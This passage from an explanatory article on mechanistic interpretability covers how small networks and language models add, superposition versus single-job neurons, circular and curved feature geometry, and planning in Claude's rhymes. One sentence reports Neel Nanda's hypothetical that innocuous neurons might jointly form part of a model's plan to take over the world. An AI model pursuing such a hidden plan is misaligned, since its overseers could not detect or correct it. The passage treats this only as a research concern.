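For 3 and 5 the factor is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 and its neighbours score 0.39. The right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin than on the clock. For 2 and 6, which are further apart on the circle, the factor is 0.22. Two numbers opposite each other have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet and the factor is 0. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

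When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to tell from one another. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it made errors on pairs with particular differences, as the pizza account predicts. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

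They then varied how much of the normal attention the network could use. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with more mostly learned the clock algorithm, and the transition was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more attention before they mostly learned the clock.

Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add, so the clock and the pizza are the best-understood solutions but may not be the most common.

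### One algorithm or two?

This variety counted against the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If tiny networks learn unrelated methods for one simple task, findings about one language model may not apply to another.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two methods are related. They downloaded a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group. Plotted for all pairs, these inputs should form a thin circle in a true clock, where they depend only on $a + b$, and a filled disc in a pizza, where they depend on the midpoint. Both networks gave a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variance in each. Across hundreds of newly trained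 networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

They also trained a network that receives $a$ and $b$ side by side instead of added together. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc, so this network is less of an exception than it seems.

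These results make it doubtful that the first layer of neurons ever receives a finished sum of angles, but they don't show that the two kinds of network are identical. Zhong and colleagues found that the two differed considerably in how much the logit of the right answer depends on $a - b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some dependence in the clock network too, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

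The arithmetic of a single neuron helps explain why a disc keeps turning up. He and colleagues studied networks with no attention layer and found that each neuron settles on one frequency. It also has a phase $\phi$, which sets where its wave starts. For their theoretical analysis they used neurons that square their input. Such a neuron computes

$$\left(\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi)\right)^2$$

and adds this amount, multiplied by $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$, to the score of each candidate $c$. The phase doubles on the way out, as He and colleagues also observed in trained networks with ordinary ReLU neurons.

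One neuron gives a poor answer, because most of the terms in this product depend on its arbitrary phase. But the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so those terms cancel when the network adds the neurons up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Multiplying out and averaging over all phases leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos w(a+b-c) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos w(2a-c) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos w(2b-c)$$

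The first term favours the right answer. The other two favour $2a$ and $2b$, which are generally wrong, but at half the strength. He and colleagues prove that the full network approximates what they call a "flawed indicator function" of the right answer, which fits this pattern. The three terms also simplify to

$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the pizza formula with a square instead of an absolute value. A network that only adds two waves and applies a simple nonlinearity therefore implements something like the pizza algorithm, and it has the same weakness when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

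*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers all of these networks. It compares the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both. In the networks, each frequency gives less precise information than a remainder does. It favours candidates that are close together on its own circle, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies favour.

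This description also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network has $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number at which the count wraps around. For $n = 113$, a probability of one half and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 3.9, so four frequencies suffice, and Nanda and colleagues found between three and five. For a number a hundred times larger, eight would do.

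The experimental results mostly match the theory. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $n$ in transformers and in other networks with learned embeddings. When $n$ was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, as we would expect if they were approximating the theorem. But one-layer networks without learned embeddings use every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why training switches from one regime to the other.

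Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Marr's cash register adds whether it works in decimal or binary, and all these networks could likewise be described as combining clues from several circles. Several algorithms can also fit the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) discusses this problem. Still, the work of 2025 makes it hard to argue that the two designs learned unrelated methods.

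### Why training finds waves

According to He et al., training finds these waves through a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. The random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest. This would explain why models with different starting weights end up with different frequencies.

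Another explanation starts from two symmetries of addition. Changing the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum, and neither does changing how they are grouped. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, a paper from March 2026, shows mathematically that a network that has learned both symmetries will arrange its embeddings along a closed helix, a loop that winds through a space of many dimensions. On this view, the circles result from the task rather than from anything specific to transformers.

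*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that some earlier theory assumes its conclusion by describing the weights as a sum of waves from the start. The paper instead starts with the statistics of the training data and identifies which of them enter the largest terms of the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. It uses these terms to explain how the dominant frequencies emerge in a two-layer network whose training data included some deliberately wrong answers.

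### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition from text, along with everything else, and the sums in that text don't wrap around. They may therefore use very different methods from a network trained only on modular addition. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 gave rather different accounts of how language models add.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in several open models, including GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3. They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, then recorded when the most important neurons were active. Many followed simple rules. One neuron might be active when the result lies in a certain range, another when a number leaves a particular remainder after division or matches a pattern of digits. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its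 rule. No single rule is enough to find the answer, but the correct answer fits more of the rules than other candidates do.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a given sum. The model's accuracy fell further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following a robust algorithm. Versions of Pythia saved earlier in training already relied on such neurons.

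Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, and fitted a curve to the models' representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. A good fit was a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

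Here $T$ is the period, or how far one counts before the circle repeats. The straight part represents the size of the number, and the circle with period 10 represents its last digit. When the fitted helix was patched in place of the real activations, the model kept much of its ability to add, so it uses this structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a + b$ with a version of the clock algorithm, and then reads the answer from it. They did not identify the exact operation that combines the two helices, which is the step where the clock and pizza algorithms differ.

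*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One approximated the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums around 92. The other computed the last digit. In it, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in an addition table, led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

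Neither path has to find the exact sum on its own. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include just one that ends in 5, so the first path only has to narrow the sum to a range such as 88 to 97. Schools teach a different method, adding the digits from right to left and carrying the 1. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, which requires adding the volume number to the year the journal began. This counts against the idea that the model has only memorised the answers to arithmetic exercises. A table of last digits is memorised in a sense, but the model also applies it to sums that the text only implies.

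### Where the accounts meet

The helix is consistent with the parallel paths. On a circle with period 100, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, much as they do with $p = 113$, so this circle can indicate only the approximate size of a sum. On a circle with period 10, the neighbours score 0.81, which makes the last digit much easier to tell. For 36 + 59, adding six tenths of a turn to nine tenths on the second circle gives one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. The two paths in Claude could therefore be how such a helix appears in an attribution graph, although that would need a direct test in the same model.

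The heuristics are harder to reconcile with the helix, because the two studies looked at some of the same models and drew different conclusions. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. A neuron that is active only near the peak of a wave with period 10 will look like a rule about last digits, while one that is active only near the peak of a slow wave will look like a rule about ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark could approximate the inputs of many neurons with helices. But the digit patterns that Nikankin and colleagues report are not all so regular, and a helix that fits well on average may still miss many exceptions.

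A collection of rough clues may not count as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues would say it does for modular addition, where each frequency is also a rough clue and the network combines several to find the answer. But a compact formula describes all the clues in those small networks, a proof shows that a few frequencies suffice, and the networks answer every possible pair correctly. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a language model. The safest conclusion seems to be that language models use regular, wave-like representations of numbers but combine them less tidily than the clock does.

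The language models in these three studies date from 2021 to 2024, and the sums were short enough for a model to answer in one step. A model that writes out its working can also carry digits in the text, which none of the three studies covers.

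## Are concepts stored in single neurons, in overlapping directions or on curves?

A neuron doesn't always represent a single concept, although giving each concept its own neuron would be the simplest way for a network to store concepts. *Zoom In*, an early article of the Circuits programme by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020), described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, knowing which ones are active doesn't tell us which concepts the network is using.

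Language models seem to have such neurons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. The learned directions need not line up with individual neurons, so each neuron can respond to several features.

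### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built the standard demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then tries to rebuild the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each $x_i$ is 0 if the feature is absent and a number up to 1 if it is present. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W$. The entry of $W^\top W$ for a pair of features is the dot product of their directions, so it measures how much one feature interferes with the output for the other. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list, with more weight on the features the researchers define as important.

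Suppose there are five features and only two dimensions. Five directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, and the most even arrangement is a pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If the directions have length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the other pairs by cos 144° = −0.81. When feature 1 alone is present at full strength, the five scores are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU replaces the negative scores with zero but leaves two false signals of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes them, at the cost of lowering the true signal to 0.69. (Lengthening every direction by a fifth, and adjusting the bias to match, would bring it back to 1.)

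The same bias gives very different results when two features are present:

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbours on the pentagon, so when both are active, the leak from each makes up for the bias on the other. But features 2 and 5 lie on either side of feature 1. When they are active together, both leak 0.31 into feature 1, and the bias cancels only one of the leaks. They also point in nearly opposite directions and so suppress each other. The network therefore outputs a weak feature 1, which was not in the input, and loses features 2 and 5. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with concepts, in which the network might treat "dog" and "heart"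 active together as "apple".

The arrangement is therefore only worthwhile if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present half the time, independently of the others, 84 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain two or more. That falls to 20 per cent if each is present a tenth of the time, and to 2 per cent at a hundredth. Elhage and colleagues found that training responds to this trade-off. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it represented all five in the pentagon.

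Large networks have much more room for features because two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.025 for the 1,600 dimensions of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. But these small overlaps add up, and with 100 such features active at once, an absent feature would receive a false signal of roughly $\sqrt{100} \times 0.025 = 0.25$. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

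The toy model shows that superposition can improve a network's performance and that training can produce it. It is weaker evidence about language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. The toy features are also unrelated by design, so the network cannot generalise across them. Many features of real texts and images resemble one another, and a network short of space could merge similar features instead of overlapping dissimilar ones. Elhage and colleagues saw a hint of this when they correlated pairs of features and the network, if short of space, sometimes kept only the average of a pair.

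### Neurons and the residual stream

People often conflate the claim that many neurons respond to unrelated things with the claim that the residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions. Either could be true without the other.

The toy model is closer to the residual stream than to a layer of neurons, because nothing happens to the individual numbers in $h$ before the network multiplies them by $W^\top$. If we apply the same rotation $R$ to every feature's direction, the output doesn't change:

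$$(RW)^\top(RW) = W^\top R^\top R W = W^\top W$$

The individual coordinates of $h$ therefore have no meaning on their own, and the same is largely true of the residual stream's coordinates. But each neuron in an MLP block applies a nonlinear function to its own value, so rotating a layer of neurons would change what the network computes. This favors aligning features with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it.

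Some overlap in the residual stream is unavoidable. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own direction to a stream with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another, which is one for every 192 neurons. The neurons' outputs would therefore overlap even if each neuron stood for a single concept, and how badly they interfered would depend on how many were active on the same token.

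A polysemantic neuron is not necessarily a sign of superposition. Neuroscientists, for example, have long studied mixed selectivity, in which neurons respond to combinations of task variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against treating all polysemantic neurons as the same phenomenon, and notes that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

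### Millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

If features are overlapping directions, sparse autoencoders should be able to recover them. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best-known attempt, found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and most had no close counterpart among the neurons. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

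Some features were surprisingly abstract. One was active on bugs in several programming languages but not on typing errors in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. When they forced it to a negative value, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge became famous. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* recounts that boosting it led the model to bring the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. At a high enough setting, the model described itself as the bridge.

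The dictionaries were also incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that a map of representations does not explain all of a model's computations.

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that later results were disappointing. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors and other practical tools built on the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. These findings don't refute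 superposition, since the hypothesis could be right and the autoencoders bad at recovering the directions. But they made the older approach of studying neurons directly seem more reasonable.

### The V in the cats and the cars

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata withdrew his own reading of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had seen the images that activate this neuron hundreds of times. When he finally spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common, he saw a V shape. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle have one.

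Other images fit this reading. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that foxes' faces activate it but a dobermann's doesn't. The pool table and the train are stronger evidence than another cat would be, because they would be hard to predict from the description "cats and cars".

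However, almost any set of objects has something in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy makes. The author means to show that a jumble can have a hidden logic, but the example also shows how easily a clever observer can invent one. A label found this way is a hypothesis until it predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common underlying feature. This more cautious claim leaves open how strongly the neuron would respond to a V on its own.

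Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car detector in one layer appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next, and Olah and Cammarata had assumed that later neurons would recombine the signal to recover the car. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. In a passage that the blog thezvi quotes, he also reports finding more than a hundred "pose" neurons in InceptionV1, each of which detects a particular pose in cars, dogs and other objects. It makes sense for a car detector to send its signal to such a neuron, even if the neuron's most striking examples are all dogs.

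Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation". During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, then from that to something else. One neuron in a language model started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers would look unrelated to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. When he translated the Bengali, it also led back to "pr".

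Both theories allow a neuron to have several triggers, but they differ on which triggers share a neuron. Under superposition, a network benefits from combining features that seldom occur together. Many combinations would work equally well, so we learn little from the particular one we find. Under recursive generalisation, each new trigger is related to an old one, so the combination is informative and the neuron's history helps to explain it.

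The essay's most controlled evidence comes from retrained versions of InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix concepts, the new one should have mixed them too.

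He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. So with less room, the networks learned coarser concepts, much as the toy network kept the average of two correlated features.

These results depend on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret, although he has put the network online for others to browse. They may also make the theory look better than it is. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 categories and has 1,024 distinct neurons in its last layer, so it could almost give every category its own neuron. A language model has to represent far more concepts.

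### How many neurons have one job?

The essay's evidence on language models comes mainly from audits. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that, by its most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. When he re-examined the model with newer tools, about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

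The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, as thezvi points out. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 described each neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. A neuron with a single clear function could therefore score badly because GPT-4 described it poorly or because the exact strength of its activation is hard to predict. The recent audits used an easier test, whether a neuron has one main meaning. GPT-2 XL has the same weights as in 2019, so the increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different criterion, but we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed. Chance matters much less, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

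A neuron pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Audits of newer models distinguish the two because many of these models use neurons that can be strongly active in either direction. The activation is a product:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation. A negative activation adds the reverse of the neuron's usual output to the residual stream, so the positive and negative poles can have different effects. Suppose a neuron responds to French recipes at one pole and to tax law at the other. Researchers who count each pole separately would record two units with one concept each, rather than one neuron with two concepts.

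The figures also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The audit tool made errors too. Because it looked only at the preceding text, it attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron in places where the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against relying on any single score, and included one only because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

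Even with the threshold fixed, the number of meanings a unit has depends on how broad the categories are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. The paper studies trends rather than giving a formal definition. It predicts that "Rosetta neurons", which recur across separately trained models, become more selective than other neurons as models grow. Such a trend is easier to defend than a percentage because the same measure applies to small and large models.

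### Objections and new tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Even if every label were correct, he would still worry about what neurons do together. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when both are active.

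Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He regards the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models.

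Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He also conceded much of Nanda's objection by accepting that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. The two still differ in emphasis. Cammarata expects each neuron that researchers understand to narrow the possible explanations of its neighbours, making the work progressively easier, while Nanda doubts that this will ever guarantee a complete picture. Their exchange leaves open whether understanding the individual neurons would be enough to understand the whole model.

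Potts had a point in October, when the essay offered only preliminary audits of language models. In a companion paper published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the blocks of neurons run on each token. On every pass they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This helps justify Cammarata's focus on strong activations, which could otherwise look like a convenient way to ignore the messy weak ones. Weak activations could still matter a great deal on a few texts without raising the average loss much.

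Tigges and colleagues also changed the criterion by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

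AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy for a specialised neuron, since random text seldom mentions Colorado. Predicting a neuron's strong activations token by token is harder. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and put such predictions in its place, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The V-shape reading still needs predictions like these on new inputs. However, all five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire.

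In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron. But in both cases it adds the token "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

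In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This fits another of Cammarata's suggestions, which Hyperdimensional quotes, that what a neuron responds to matters less than what it does to the flow of information. It doesn't mean that each fact has its own neuron, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

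All this evidence concerns neurons in MLP blocks, and the residual stream may need a different approach. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects researchers to study attention by taking its parameters apart, and the residual stream with methods that look for multidimensional features. In image models, such methods have found a rabbit feature that occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

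### Weekdays on a circle

The usual account of superposition treats a feature as a single direction. The further the activations go in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues looked for exceptions that are irreducible, meaning that they can't be split into independent parts of lower dimension or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped similar directions from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the weekdays lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

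A circle takes up two dimensions, and neither means much alone. If Monday is at 0° and each following day is a seventh of a turn further on, the horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them. On the vertical coordinate, Monday is at 0, Tuesday at 0.78 and Thursday at 0.43, which puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Only the two coordinates together give the day and its place in the week. A sparse autoencoder can obscure the circle, because it may give each day its own direction, and seven separate dictionary entries don't show the order of the days.

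To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama answered 29. On 144 questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right. The researchers then changed only the part of the activations that lay in the plane of the circle, moving it to the position of a different day or month. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as patching all of the token's activations at the same layer.

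The weekday questions are modular addition with $p = 7$. If Monday is 0, then Friday is 4. Five days after Friday is 9, which wraps around to 2, or Wednesday. A circle suits the rotation method that small networks learn for such sums. But finding the days on a circle does not establish that a language model adds by rotating, and finding numbers on a helix does not establish this for ordinary addition either.

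### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues described a more elaborate shape in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text with line breaks at a fixed width and studied how the model predicts where the next break will come. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break. It must also infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word still fits.

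The model could store the count in two obvious ways. It could use a single direction $v$ and write $cv$ for a count of $c$. A later component that reads the count through a direction $r$ would then get $c\,(v \cdot r)$, which only rises or falls steadily as $c$ grows, so it could indicate that a line is long but could not peak at 40 characters. Alternatively, the model could use a separate perpendicular direction for every count. This would allow sharp peaks, but it would take about 150 dimensions for lines of up to 150 characters, and the representation of 41 would be no more similar to that of 42 than to that of 120.

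Gurnee and colleagues found that the model uses a compromise between the two. The counts lie along a curve that bends through about six dimensions, so similar counts are close together and a reading direction can still pick out one stretch of the curve. A sparse autoencoder describes the same curve as overlapping features, each active over a range of counts. The ranges get wider as the count increases, so the model represents long lines less precisely than short ones. Both descriptions are correct, but the list of features doesn't show the curve's shape, which the next step depends on.

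For that step, the model compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the count aligns best with a width slightly larger than itself. The heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one of them could. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate the words that fit from those that don't.

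Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary text. These characters mark the start of a section in some listings of code changes. After the insertion, some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break attended to "@@" instead, and the model became worse at predicting where the line should end. Most other pairs of characters had much less effect.

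## Do language models plan ahead and work through intermediate steps?

A language model's basic training consists of predicting the next token, so we might expect it never to look further ahead. In a rhyming couplet, it would write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Lindsey and colleagues call this improvisation, and they initially expected to find it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that adds numbers along two parallel paths.

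### A rhyme chosen before the line

The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced back from "rabbit" indicates that the model had candidates for the last word before it began the second line. Rhyme features on the word "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token between the two lines, and these in turn activated features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

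Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, and the model switched to "habit" and changed the words before it too. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, quote one of the new lines as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a second graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This may be why the earlier words changed, since the model is less likely to write "like" without a rabbit to compare the hunger to.

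In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this at each token of the prompt in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with the injected word. For example, one poem began with a silver moon and its gentle light, and without the injection the model ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the scene but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced "a timid hare", so it may represent the animal more than the word.

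Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and these experiments are strong evidence of planning in those poems. In the other half, their dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model may also need several steps to produce just the next token. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model never writes "Texas", so its output doesn't show whether it took the same two steps internally or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

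The attribution graph contains both kinds of route. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

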